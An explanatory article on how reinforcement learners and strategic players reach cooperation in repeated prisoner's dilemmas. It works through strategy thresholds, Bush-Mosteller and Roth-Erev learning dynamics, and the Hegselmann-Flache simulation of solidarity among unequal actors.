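# How learning agents and strategic players reach cooperation in repeated prisoner's dilemmas

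## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and the players compared

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed puzzles of this form in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, which was studying game theory for its possible use in nuclear strategy. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the name and the story of two prisoners in separate cells, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

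When the same two players meet repeatedly, even selfish players can end up cooperating, though they can do so in different ways. Strategic players work out how their choices will affect later rounds. Learners repeat actions that have brought them good results, and they need not understand the game. Researchers have studied learners since the 1950s, at first with small mathematical models and more recently with neural networks and language models. They want to know when learners reach cooperation, how long it takes and how stable it is.

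### A single round

Four payoffs define the game. T is the payoff for defecting on a cooperator, R the payoff for mutual cooperation, P the payoff for mutual defection, and S the payoff for cooperating with a defector. They must satisfy T > R > P > S. In the running example T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, so that one player's payoffs look like this:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
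| **Cooperate** | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| **Defect** | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A player who defects gets 4 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector, while a player who cooperates gets 3 and 0 respectively. Defection therefore dominates, meaning that it gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A player can see this without knowing the other's payoffs or intentions. Two players who reason this way get 1 each, when they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone.

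The repeated game is usually defined with the added condition that R exceeds the average of T and S. Here R is 3 and the average is 2, so two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating every round.

### What repetition changes

In a repeated game, a player can punish a defection in a later round, which gives the other player a reason to cooperate. That reason can disappear if both players know when the game will end. Suppose they know there will be exactly ten rounds. Both defect in the tenth because there is no later round in which to be punished. Since nothing they do in the ninth can change that, both defect in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction. Embrey, Frechette and Yuksel (2017) attribute the unravelling of cooperation to the requirement that threats be credible, since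 no one can credibly threaten to punish in a last round in which everyone defects anyway.

The argument depends on a great deal of shared certainty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if one player thinks there is even a slight chance that the other won't always defect, cooperating for much of the game can become the rational choice.

Most work avoids the problem by not fixing the number of rounds. After each round the game continues with probability δ, called the discount factor. The expected number of rounds is then 1/(1 − δ), which *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* derives by summing the chances of reaching each round. With δ = 0.9, players can expect ten rounds. One can also read δ as the weight a player gives the next round relative to the current one, and the mathematics hardly changes.

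### Three strategies and the patience they require

A strategy for the repeated game is a rule that gives a move for every possible history of play. Three simple ones recur throughout the literature:

- Grim trigger cooperates until the other player first defects and then defects for ever.
- Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last action after a good payoff (T or R) and changes it after a bad one (P or S).

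Suppose the other player uses grim trigger. Cooperating in every round earns R + δR + δ²R + …, which sums to R/(1 − δ). Defecting earns T once and P in every round after that, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the running example, this threshold is (4 − 3)/(4 − 1) = 1/3. At δ = 1/3, cooperation and defection both earn 4.5. At δ = 0.9, cooperation earns 30 and defection earns 13. Waiting a few rounds before defecting does not help, because the player faces the same comparison whenever it defects. The threat is also credible, since a player who expects the other to defect forever can do no better than to defect too. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, reach the same threshold after rescaling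 the payoffs so that R becomes 1 and P becomes 0. The extra gain from defecting on a cooperator is then g, which is 1/2 here, and the condition becomes δ ≥ g/(1 + g).

No strategy punishes a first defection more severely than grim trigger, so its condition is the weakest under which any conditional cooperation can survive. In *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) credits this result to Hegselmann and Flache (2000), in *Rational and adaptive playing*. With the running payoffs, strategic players cannot sustain conditional cooperation below 1/3.

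Tit for tat forgives, so a player can try to exploit it by alternating between defection and cooperation, as well as by defecting forever. Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, for a total of (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Steady cooperation does at least as well when δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S). Axelrod's condition covers both kinds of exploitation by requiring δ to be at least as large as the greater of (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S). With the running payoffs, T + S equals R + P, so the two fractions are equal, at 1/3. In games where they differ, tit for tat may need more patient players than grim trigger does.

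Tit for tat can also require a punishment that a strategic player would rather not carry out. Suppose one of two tit for tat players defects once, with δ = 0.9. If the victim copies the defection, the two then take turns defecting, and the victim's total from that point is 4/(1 − 0.81), about 21. If the victim cooperates instead, mutual cooperation resumes and the total is 30. So although tit for tat is a Nash equilibrium with itself, it is generally not subgame perfect, which would require it to be the best reply after every possible history.

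Players must be more patient for win-stay, lose-shift to sustain cooperation. A constant defector earns T, then P, then T again against this strategy, because it returns to cooperation after every round of mutual defection. Over each pair of rounds, cooperating earns at least as much as defecting when R + δR ≥ T + δP, or δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − P), which is 1/2 in the running example. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* (LaPorte, Pracher and Pal, 2026) gives a general condition for cooperative strategies that depend only on the previous round, and it yields the same three thresholds of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2.

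### What each kind of player must know and compute

The calculations above assume a fully strategic player, who needs the payoffs, the value of δ and a belief about the other's strategy. Standard theory also assumes that each player knows the other is rational and can calculate without limit. The demands on such a player grow quickly as strategies take more past rounds into account. LaPorte and colleagues count 32 deterministic strategies that look back one round, and their formula gives about 2.1 million that look back two. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Co-operation and limited rationality* describes such players as "hyper-rational", since they must anticipate all the possible reactions of others.

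Partially rational players look ahead, but with limits. Some choose from a short list of strategies. Others make occasional errors, such as a player who copies the other's last move 99 times in 100 and otherwise does the opposite. A short horizon is the easiest limit to analyze. Suppose a player facing grim trigger counts only the payoffs from this round and the next, and assumes that cooperating now will bring cooperation in the next round. The player compares 3 + 3δ from cooperating with 4 + δ from defecting, and cooperates only if δ is at least 1/2. Counting one more round lowers this threshold to about 0.37, and it approaches 1/3 as the horizon lengthens. A player who considers only the present round always defects. A short horizon can therefore prevent cooperation at values of δ high enough for a player with full foresight to cooperate.

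A learner can manage with far less. It needs to know what it did, what it received and how to adjust. Many learning models add an aspiration level, the payoff above which the learner counts an outcome as satisfactory and tends to repeat the action. David and Vivian Kraines studied a family of such rules, *n*-Pavlov, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. The learner holds a probability of cooperating and moves it by one step of size 1/*n* after the payoffs R and P, and by two steps after T and S. Its current probability and its last payoff are all it has to remember. It never consults the payoff table, the other player's reasoning or δ. (Some learners do carry a discount factor: Q-learning, a reinforcement learning method, estimates the long-run value of each action.)

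A player's moves do not always show whether it is a learner or a strategic player. With *n* = 1, the Kraines rule is win-stay, lose-shift, which a strategic player might also adopt after calculating that it is in its interest. But if both players are told that δ has fallen from 0.9 to 0.2, the strategic player defects at once, because 0.2 is below 1/3, while the learner continues as before until its own payoffs lead it to change. The δ conditions for what strategic players can sustain therefore do not by themselves predict what learners will do.

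### Four meanings of "slower"

The claim that learners converge to cooperation more slowly than strategic players could refer to the number of rounds before lasting cooperation begins, the share of runs that ever reach it, the level of cooperation at the end, or the time a pair needs to recover from a defection. A pair of learners can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

Time to cooperation, measured in rounds, means little without a criterion for when cooperation counts as lasting. Two learners may cooperate for fifty rounds by luck and then start defecting. A criterion of ten consecutive cooperative rounds would count this as lasting cooperation, but a criterion of a thousand would not. Some criteria do not refer to cooperation. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated learners keep revising their strategies until neither has accepted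 a new one for 10,000 steps. This shows that the learners have settled, possibly on mutual defection.

The share of runs that reach cooperation is a separate measure from how quickly they reach it. In simulations by Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia, 90% of trials had reached steady mutual cooperation after ten million generations of strategies competing and mutating. That figure doesn't measure how long those trials took to get there. The two measures can also conflict. Suppose one learning rule brings 30% of pairs to lasting cooperation by round 200 and leaves the rest defecting, while another brings 90% there, but only around round 2,000. The first looks better at round 500 and much worse at round 5,000. An average time taken over successful runs alone would also favour the first, because it leaves out the failures.

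A final cooperation level of 50% is similarly ambiguous, because every pair may be cooperating half the time, or half the pairs may always cooperate while the rest never do. Experimentation also limits how high the level can go. If each learner picks a random action in 10% of rounds, it defects by chance in 5% of all rounds, so both can cooperate in only about 90% of rounds, however well they have learned.

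Recovery concerns what happens after cooperation has begun. The table shows two players with the same strategy who cooperate (C) until the first player defects (D) by mistake. The first player's move comes first in each cell.

| Strategy of both players | Mistake | Next round | Second round after | Third round after | Long-run payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger | D, C | C, D | D, D | D, D | 1 |
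| Tit for tat | D, C | C, D | D, C | C, D | 2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 3 |

Grim trigger never recovers from a single mistake, which is one reason it did badly in the second of Axelrod's computer tournaments. Under tit for tat, a single mistake makes the players take turns defecting until another mistake interrupts the pattern. If mistakes keep occurring, however rarely, the long-run average payoff is the mean of the four payoffs, which is again 2 in the running example. Under win-stay, lose-shift, both players return to cooperation after one round of mutual defection. *Adaptive Strategy Wins Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2002) singles out this error-correcting property. This ranking is nearly the reverse of the ranking by patience, since win-stay, lose-shift recovers best from mistakes but requires the highest δ.

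### Small steps and long waits

"Slow learning" can also mean either a small learning rate, where each experience changes the learner only a little, or a long time to cooperation. Smaller steps often lead to longer waits, but the relation need not be proportional. In the Kraines family, the step is 1/*n*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the time to cooperation grows exponentially with *n*, which is why Kraines and Kraines preferred *n* = 3 or 4.

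The starting point also matters. A learner with tiny steps that begins close to full cooperation may need to change very little to reach it, whereas one with large steps may reach cooperation quickly and lose it after the next bad payoff. Against opponents who cooperate with a fixed probability of at least one half, *n*-Pavlov learners with smaller steps do slightly better than those with larger ones.

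### Sustaining cooperation and arriving at it

Two players who both adopt tit for tat cooperate from the first round, so their time to cooperation is zero. This figure assumes that both players have already settled on tit for tat, and the equilibrium conditions do not explain how they came to do so. The zero is therefore not directly comparable to the hundreds or thousands of rounds a learner may need.

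Always defecting is also an equilibrium, at every value of δ. In the running example with δ = 0.9, two grim trigger players earn 30 each and two constant defectors earn 10 each, and no player in either pair can gain by switching strategy alone. Many other equilibria lie between these two. The folk theorem states that sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player at least what it could secure on its own. Caution can prevent cooperation even between two willing players, if each plans to defect until the other has cooperated. Players who are unsure of each other must also consider how much they would lose by being the only one to cooperate, which game theorists study as risk dominance.

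In both experiments and simulations, players can fail to cooperate even when an equilibrium supports cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that experimental subjects cooperated more, on average, when an equilibrium could support it, but that in many such games a large fraction still defected. LaPorte and colleagues found something comparable in a simulated population of 50 players who copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. Cooperation was highest when both players always moved at the same time and fell to low levels when one usually moved first, even though cooperative equilibria exist under both arrangements. They present this as one representative example, with δ = 0.99 and a single set of payoffs, so it shows that such a failure can happen but not how common it is. The speed at which strategic players reach cooperation is therefore undefined until someone specifies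 how they form and revise their expectations of each other.

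## Learners that repeat what satisfied them, 1955 to 2008

Learning models specify where each player starts and how each payoff changes its next choice, both of which the equilibrium conditions leave open, so one can calculate or simulate how long a pair takes to reach cooperation. In a 1955 book, Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller set out the model behind most of the early work. It is a mathematical version of the law of effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike drew from animal experiments in the 1890s. The law says that animals tend to repeat a response that brings satisfaction and to drop one that brings discomfort.

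Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah applied the model to the prisoner's dilemma in 1965. The sociologist Michael Macy later used it to explain how two people might escape mutual defection without understanding the game. His 1989 paper, *Walking out of Social Traps*, treated reciprocity as a kind of conditioning, in which each player's moves reward or punish the other's. In a 1991 paper he called the escape "stochastic collusion", in which a chance run of matching moves leads the pair into lasting cooperation. Macy and Andreas Flache extended the analysis to other social dilemmas in 2002. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas*, rebuilt Macy and Flache's model and found that its behaviour depends heavily on how fast the players learn. Their main example uses the same payoffs as the running example here.

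### The Bush-Mosteller rule

Each learner holds one number, *p*, its probability of cooperating. It chooses a move at random according to *p*, receives a payoff and compares this with its aspiration level *A*. The comparison gives a stimulus:

s = (payoff − A) / (largest absolute difference between any payoff and A).

The stimulus lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive when the payoff exceeds the aspiration. The learner then adjusts the probability of the action it has just taken, here called *x*:

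- if s ≥ 0, new x = x + (1 − x) · l · s
- if s < 0, new x = x + x · l · s

Here *l* is the learning rate, a constant between 0 and 1. A satisfying payoff moves *x* part of the way to 1, and a disappointing one moves it part of the way to 0. The other action gets the remaining probability.

In the running example, the aspiration is A = 2. The payoffs furthest from it are T = 4 and S = 0, so the largest difference is 2. The table shows how each outcome changes a learner's probability of cooperating.

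| Own move, other's move | Payoff | Stimulus | Change in p | p after one round, from 0.5 with l = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 0.5 | + (1 − p)l/2 | 0.625 |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | −1 | − pl | 0.25 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4 | 1 | − pl | 0.25 |
| Defect, defect | 1 | −0.5 | + (1 − p)l/2 | 0.625 |

Mutual defection raises *p* as much as mutual cooperation does, because both players are disappointed with defecting and become less likely to repeat it. When the moves differ, *p* falls for both players, because the cooperator received a bad payoff for cooperating and the defector a good one for defecting. Two learners who start with the same *p* therefore always have the same *p*, although they choose their moves independently.

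The rule resembles the *n*-Pavlov rules of Kraines and Kraines, which also move twice as far after T and S as after R and P, but a Bush-Mosteller step depends on how far *p* still has to go. In *Learning*, a survey chapter on such models, Macy, Benard and Flache (2017) say that the rule approximates win-stay, lose-shift when *l* is close to 1. They also point out that a Bush-Mosteller learner can learn how often to cooperate but not when, because it can't tell one situation from another. It therefore can't learn tit for tat. When two such learners cooperate, neither is deliberately threatening to punish the other.

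### Where the learners settle

Macy and Flache described two kinds of equilibrium. In a self-reinforcing equilibrium, each player keeps repeating one action because it pays more than the player's aspiration level, A. With A = 2, mutual cooperation is the only such equilibrium, because no other outcome pays both players more than 2.

A self-correcting equilibrium is a mixed state in which rises and falls in *p* cancel on average. To find it, suppose both learners cooperate with probability *p*. Their moves match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which raises *p* by (1 − p)l/2. They differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which lowers it by pl. The expected change is

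[p² + (1 − p)²] · (1 − p)l/2 − 2p(1 − p) · pl,

which simplifies to

l(1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²).

The expected change is zero at p = 1, the self-reinforcing equilibrium, and where p² + p − 0.5 = 0. The positive solution is p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.37. The expected change is positive below 0.37 and negative above it, so the learners tend to return to this value from either side. There, both cooperate in only 13% of rounds and both defect in 40%. Each averages about 1.73 per round, less than its aspiration and far below the 3 from steady cooperation.

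Flache and Macy (2002) required only that the expected change be zero and that reward and punishment both remain possible. Izquierdo and colleagues tightened the definition because learners who move away from a state that meets both conditions may not return to it. Their counterexample is a Stag Hunt, a game in which mutual cooperation gives the highest payoff and cooperating alone gives the lowest. With both learners at 0.5, the expected change is zero, but a small deviation can send them away from that point permanently. Under the stricter definition, the learners' expected movement must bring them back from any nearby state. The point at 0.37 in the running example meets this test.

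The learning rate affects how likely the learners are to leave the self-correcting equilibrium. It cancels out of the equation, so it does not change where that equilibrium lies.

### How a lucky run becomes permanent

Two learners with *p* = 0.9 and *l* = 0.5 make matching moves 82% of the time, and *p* then rises by 0.025. The other 18% of the time, it falls by 0.45. The expected change is about −0.06, even though *p* is more likely to rise than fall. Izquierdo and colleagues point out a puzzle in this model, which is that pairs end up cooperating although the average movement from every state except full cooperation is towards the equilibrium at 0.37.

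The explanation lies in how quickly the risk of a defection shrinks. Each round of mutual cooperation multiplies the remaining chance of defecting, 1 − p, by (1 − l/2). After *t* such rounds from a starting probability p₀, each learner defects with probability (1 − p₀)(1 − l/2)ᵗ. The chance that neither ever defects again is therefore the product, over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of

(1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − l/2)ᵗ)².

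Although the product has infinitely many factors, it does not fall to zero, because the factors approach 1 quickly enough. For l = 0.5 and p₀ = 0.9 it comes to about 44%, the figure Izquierdo and colleagues give. The same formula gives these values for other cases:

| Starting p | l = 0.5 | l = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 0.14% |
| 0.5 | 0.83% | 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ |

The smaller learning rate does so badly because the lucky run has to last much longer. Starting from *p* = 0.5, learners with l = 0.5 need 14 consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation to bring *p* above 0.99. Learners with l = 1/16 need 124, and early in that run each is still about as likely to defect as to cooperate.

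These figures understate the chance of escape, since mutual defection also raises *p*. If the run can include any round in which both players make the same move, its chance starting from p₀ = 0.5 rises to about 3% for l = 0.5 and roughly 3 × 10⁻¹³ for l = 1/16. Some escapes also include one or two mismatched rounds, but the chance remains far smaller at the lower learning rate. For small *l*, halving the learning rate roughly doubles the length of the run required, and so roughly squares an already small chance.

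A pair that fails can start a new run right after the next mismatch, and near the self-correcting equilibrium mismatches occur about every two rounds. For fast learners, each attempt has about a 1% chance of success, so they can expect to succeed within a few hundred rounds. Slow learners get as many attempts, but almost none of those attempts can succeed.

### 512 rounds or more than two million

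Izquierdo and colleagues simulated this game 1,000 times at each learning rate, with both players starting at a 0.5 probability of cooperating. At l = 0.5, nearly every pair was almost certain to cooperate after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around a probability of 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

Cutting the learning rate to one-eighth slowed learning by far more than a factor of eight. A proportional slowdown would have required 4,096 rounds, but the slow learners had still not reached mutual cooperation after 512 times that many. Izquierdo (2008), in *Advancing Learning and Evolutionary Game Theory with an Application to Social Dilemmas*, nevertheless proves that these learners converge to mutual cooperation with probability 1, whatever the learning rate. The result also covers a group whose members meet in random pairs, although larger groups take longer.

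To describe what happens in the meantime, Izquierdo and colleagues borrow three terms from the economists Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Richard Vaughan:

- In the medium run, the learners move from their starting point towards the first equilibrium they will stay near.
- In the long run, they linger around it.
- In the ultralong run, they have reached the behaviour that the theory predicts for unlimited time.

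When *l* is small, the medium run follows the expected change closely. One can treat *p* as moving along a smooth curve, with time measured by the number of rounds multiplied by *l*:

dp/dt = (1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²).

Izquierdo proves that actual play stays as close to this curve as one likes if *l* is small enough and the number of rounds times *l* stays within a fixed limit. The random scatter around the curve shrinks in proportion to the square root of *l*. Near 0.37, the equation implies that learners with *l* = 1/16 close about two-thirds of the remaining distance to the equilibrium every 15 rounds. They therefore reach it within a few dozen rounds and then stay for more than two million. With *l* = 0.5 the three periods overlap, because the jumps are so large that the pair barely settles near 0.37 before a jump moves it away.

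Anyone who stopped the slow simulation after 10,000 rounds, or even a million, would see a stable pattern and might reasonably conclude that these learners do not cooperate. The curve would support this conclusion, because it leads to 0.37 from every starting point except full cooperation. The curve becomes inaccurate only over very long periods, when rare runs of luck matter more than the average movement.

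Measuring time to cooperation in this model requires a threshold for *p* below 1, such as 0.99. Each step covers only part of the remaining distance, so *p* can approach 1 but never reach it, and there is always some chance of another defection. Macy and Flache nevertheless reported that in some of their experiments every run had locked into mutual cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues explain that a simulation showing *p* at exactly 1 has departed from the model, for instance through rounding errors.

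Large steps can be a disadvantage in other kinds of game. In *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, a mathematical study of large and varied populations, the learners settle at a Nash equilibrium only if all of them learn slowly, and fast learning makes behaviour unstable or chaotic. Fast learners do well in the prisoner's dilemma because mutual cooperation is not a Nash equilibrium of the single round. On average, learning moves the pair away from mutual cooperation, so they need large random jumps to reach it.

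### Aspirations that are too low or too high

All of this assumes an aspiration level of 2. The aspiration determines which outcomes satisfy both players, and therefore where they can lock in. Leaving aside aspirations exactly equal to a payoff, Izquierdo's results imply the following for the running example:

| Aspiration level | Outcomes that can lock in | Eventual behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | All four | Depends on the start and on chance |
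| Between 0 and 1 | Mutual cooperation, mutual defection | Depends on the start and on chance |
| Between 1 and 3 | Mutual cooperation | Cooperation with probability 1 |
| Above 3 | None | The players keep varying their moves |

With an aspiration below 1, the mutual defection payoff of 1 satisfies both players, so they become more likely to defect again rather than being driven away from defection by disappointment. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs with an aspiration of 0.5, a learning rate of l = 0.5 and a starting probability of cooperating of 0.9 for both learners. About 70% of pairs converged to mutual cooperation, but 30% converged to mutual defection despite the high starting probability.

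With an aspiration above 3, even mutual cooperation leaves both players dissatisfied. At an aspiration of 3.5, R gives a stimulus of −1/7, so each round of mutual cooperation makes both players a little less likely to cooperate. The expected change in p is zero near p = 0.43. This is more cooperation than the slow learners above show in their first two million rounds, but a chance run of mutual cooperation cannot make cooperation permanent.

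With an aspiration between 1 and 3, cooperation is certain eventually, but the range that works in practice is narrower. At an aspiration of 2.9, mutual cooperation gives a stimulus of only about 0.03, so *p* climbs very slowly even when both players keep cooperating. For learners with l = 0.5 whose *p* starts at 0.9, the chance of an unbroken run of mutual cooperation falls from 44% at an aspiration of 2 to about seven in a million at 2.9. At an aspiration of 1.1, mutual defection barely disappoints the players, so a pair that drifts into it takes a long time to leave.

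Some models let the aspiration follow the average of recent payoffs. Macy and colleagues observe that players then get used to whatever they experience often enough. After many rounds of mutual defection, the aspiration falls towards 1 and players feel less pressure to change. Many rounds of cooperation raise it towards 3, leaving the payoff of 4 for defecting as the only real improvement. Theorists have still found mutual cooperation to be a common long-run outcome in a broad family of aspiration-based models. Izquierdo and colleagues caution that those results assume inertia, a tendency to repeat the last action, which the Bush-Mosteller rule lacks.

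### What small mistakes undo

Lock-in requires that neither player ever defect again, so accidental moves can break it. Izquierdo and colleagues added such errors to the model. A learner that intends to cooperate with probability *p* actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), where ε is the error rate. The chance of a defection therefore stays at or above ε however close *p* comes to 1, and mutual cooperation cannot continue forever.

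If each player errs once in 1,000 rounds, one of them will slip about every 500 rounds. At a learning rate of l = 0.5, a slip during near-certain cooperation takes both players' probability of cooperating, *p*, from about 1 to about 0.5. In the simulations, such pairs soon recovered and cooperated until the next mistake. At l = 0.25, a slip takes *p* only to about 0.75, but these slower learners could lose more cooperation because they usually needed many more rounds to recover. Once further mismatches had pulled *p* down towards 0.37, their smaller steps made a return to cooperation much less likely.

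Errors also change which equilibrium survives when there are two. With an aspiration of 0.5, both mutual cooperation and mutual defection can lock in, but a single mistake weakens mutual cooperation and strengthens mutual defection. If both players are cooperating almost all the time, with l = 0.5, and one defects by mistake, it receives 4, the best payoff in the game, and its *p* falls at once to about 0.5. If both are defecting almost all the time and one cooperates by mistake, it receives 0, which is below its aspiration, so it becomes even less likely to cooperate. The other receives 4 for defecting and becomes even more likely to defect. Mutual defection weakens only when both players cooperate in the same round, which happens about once in a million rounds with an error rate of 1 in 1,000.

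Izquierdo and colleagues averaged 10,000 runs at each error rate and found that mutual defection appears to be the only stochastically stable equilibrium, meaning the only one that remains robust as errors become very rare. Their evidence for this comes from simulation, and they left a general characterization for later work. Without errors, however, the same learners, starting from 0.9, reached cooperation more than twice as often as defection.

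Izquierdo connects this to a broader pattern in games between learners. An outcome tends to be stable if a player who departs from it alone hurts itself but not the other player. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma meets both conditions, while mutual cooperation meets neither because a lone defector gains at its partner's expense.

### The Roth-Erev model and shrinking steps

A Bush-Mosteller learner takes steps of the same relative size in its millionth round as in its first. People and animals generally change less and less with practice, a regularity psychologists call the power law of learning. In 1995, the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev proposed a model in which learning slows in this way.

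Their learner keeps a running total for each action, called its propensity, to which it adds every payoff it receives from that action. It then chooses each action in proportion to its total:

probability of cooperating = q(C) / (q(C) + q(D)).

In the basic version the aspiration level is zero, so no payoff in the running example counts as a punishment. If a learner begins with a total of 1 for each action and its first round is mutual cooperation, the total for cooperating rises to 4 and the probability of cooperating rises from 0.5 to 4/5. If both totals are 150, the same payoff raises the probability only from 0.5 to about 0.505. In general, a payoff of 3 for cooperating raises the probability *p* of cooperating by 3(1 − *p*)/(*Q* + 3), where *Q* is the sum of the totals before the payoff. The steps get smaller over time because *Q* keeps growing.

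This makes early luck very important. Two such learners have about a 12% chance of both cooperating in all of the first three rounds, which raises each one's probability of cooperating to 0.91. When *Q* has reached 300 and *p* is 0.5, the same rise takes 450 consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation. Macy and colleagues criticize the basic model because it tends to get stuck on whatever happened often enough early on, and a new action hardly affects the learner's behaviour even if it earns a higher payoff than anything before it.

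Early cooperation is not permanent, however. As long as both players cooperate, the total for defecting stays at 1 while that for cooperating rises by 3 per round. The chance of defecting then falls roughly as 1/(3t), where *t* is the number of rounds, which is too slow to rule out a later defection. The chance that both players cooperate in every round is about 1.2% over 100 rounds and 0.26% over 1,000, and it continues towards zero. For Bush-Mosteller learners with l = 0.5 who also start with a 0.5 chance of cooperating, it levels off at 0.83%. The average reward in the basic Roth-Erev model also favours defection, because whatever the other player does, defecting adds exactly 1 more to a total than cooperating would.

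Roth and Erev dealt with the shrinking steps by adding forgetting. In each round the learner reduces both totals by a small fraction before adding the new payoff. If it forgets 10% per round and keeps earning 3, the sum of its totals levels off at 30, and its steps stop shrinking. The total for an unused action falls by 10% per round, so the chance of defecting during a run of cooperation shrinks geometrically, as it does in the Bush-Mosteller model. A lucky run of cooperation can then last forever, but a run of mutual defection can too, because a payoff of 1 still counts as a reward when the aspiration is zero.

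Flache and Macy combined the Bush-Mosteller and Roth-Erev models into a general model that includes each as a special case. Both original models predict stochastic collusion, in which a random walk takes the players out of a poor equilibrium and into self-reinforcing cooperation. The power law affects when the walk can succeed. Roth-Erev learners with an aspiration of 2 and no forgetting take large steps early on, like Bush-Mosteller learners with a high learning rate, and can reach cooperation quickly. Their effective learning rate then keeps falling, and escape from the poor equilibrium soon becomes almost impossible. A pair that misses its early chances may never cooperate, however long it plays. Izquierdo makes the related mathematical point that if learning slows at a suitable rate, actual behaviour generally follows its expected path in the long run. For these learners that path does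 not lead to cooperation, and there is no ultralong run in which chance eventually produces it.

Izquierdo and colleagues discuss another problem with this family of models. Many people learn to cooperate in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, but most of the reinforcement models that economists had fitted to experiments predicted that they would not. In 2001 Erev and Roth attributed this failure to the earlier models' reinforcing single moves, either cooperating or defecting. They let learners reinforce whole strategies instead, including tit for tat.

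The running example shows why this helps. Over ten rounds, tit for tat earns 30 against itself and 9 against constant defection, while constant defection earns 13 against tit for tat and 10 against itself. Defection no longer dominates, because tit for tat earns more on average whenever the other player uses tit for tat more than one time in 18. A learner that would have learned to defect when choosing single moves can now learn to cooperate from the same rewards.

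## Rational and adaptive players set side by side, 1996 to 2001

The models described so far contain only learners, so they cannot show whether strategic players in the same situation would cooperate more, sooner or more reliably. In the late 1990s Rainer Hegselmann and Andreas Flache made that comparison in a simulation where people of unequal need decide whom to help and where to settle.

### Egoists who calculate

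Hegselmann, a philosopher then at Bremen, developed the model in the mid-1990s. According to *Hegselmann, R*, a profile from the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, he wanted to know whether networks of solidarity could emerge among unequal rational egoists who choose their partners opportunistically. An English account appeared in 1996, and Hegselmann and Flache (1998) describe the set-up in detail. They place 315 actors on a board of 21 by 21 cells that wraps round at the edges, and each actor plays with up to four neighbours. The actors fall into nine classes of equal size, and an actor's chance of needing help in a given period ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, depending on class.

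An actor in need gets 5 if the neighbour helps and 1 otherwise. An actor who is not in need gets 7 for moving on and 6 for helping. Help raises the recipient's payoff by 4 and lowers the helper's by 1. Nobody has a reason to help in a single period, but two neighbours with similar risks both gain if they help each other over time, so their game is a prisoner's dilemma.

A relationship can end when either actor gets an opportunity to move. If each has a 5% chance of one per period, the probability that neither gets one is 0.95², or about 0.90, and this probability replaces δ. It falls to 0.81 when each actor's chance is 10% and to 0.72 when it is 15%.

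Suppose an actor needs help with probability *a* and its neighbour with probability *b*. Help is possible only when one of them needs it and the other does not. The actor's expected net gain per period from mutual support is therefore

G = 4a(1 − b) − b(1 − a).

Helping today lowers the actor's payoff by 1 and preserves future payoffs worth δG/(1 − δ), so the actor should help if δ ≥ 1/(1 + G). *Simulation in the Social Sciences* (Held, 2009), a set of slides on the model, gives the same condition for a cooperative equilibrium. The condition must hold for both neighbours.

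| Own risk | Neighbour's risk | Net gain G | δ required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.79 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.25 | Impossible |

The classes separate because an actor with a risk of 0.1 would lose by entering a pact with one at 0.5, where it would give help far more often than it received it. Two actors at 0.1 both gain from a pact, but so rarely that they can sustain it only if migration is infrequent. The same is true of two actors at 0.9, who are often in need at the same time and then cannot help each other.

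Actors who get an opportunity to move can choose any empty cell in an 11-by-11 window around them. Held explains that they know everyone's risk and the migration chance, and that they maximize their expected payoff under a pessimistic scenario. Starting from random positions, actors with similar risks gathered in clusters, and the risk classes formed rings. The middle classes gained most. Held questions how robust these results are, because they rest largely on pictures and on three migration chances that may have needed tuning.

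Hegselmann and Flache also give the calculating actors a considerable advantage. They point out that the support game has many other equilibria, but assume the players have already solved the problem of choosing among them, so two suitable neighbours can support each other from their first period together.

### The same world with learners

Flache and Hegselmann then replaced the rational egoists with learners who decide both whom to support and where to move according to the law of effect. In their 1999 comparison, support networks still formed and the classes still separated, but the networks were considerably more fragile and less extensive than those of the rational egoists. Relaxing the assumption of rationality thus lowered the predicted level of solidarity, although critics often complain that rational-choice models already predict too little.

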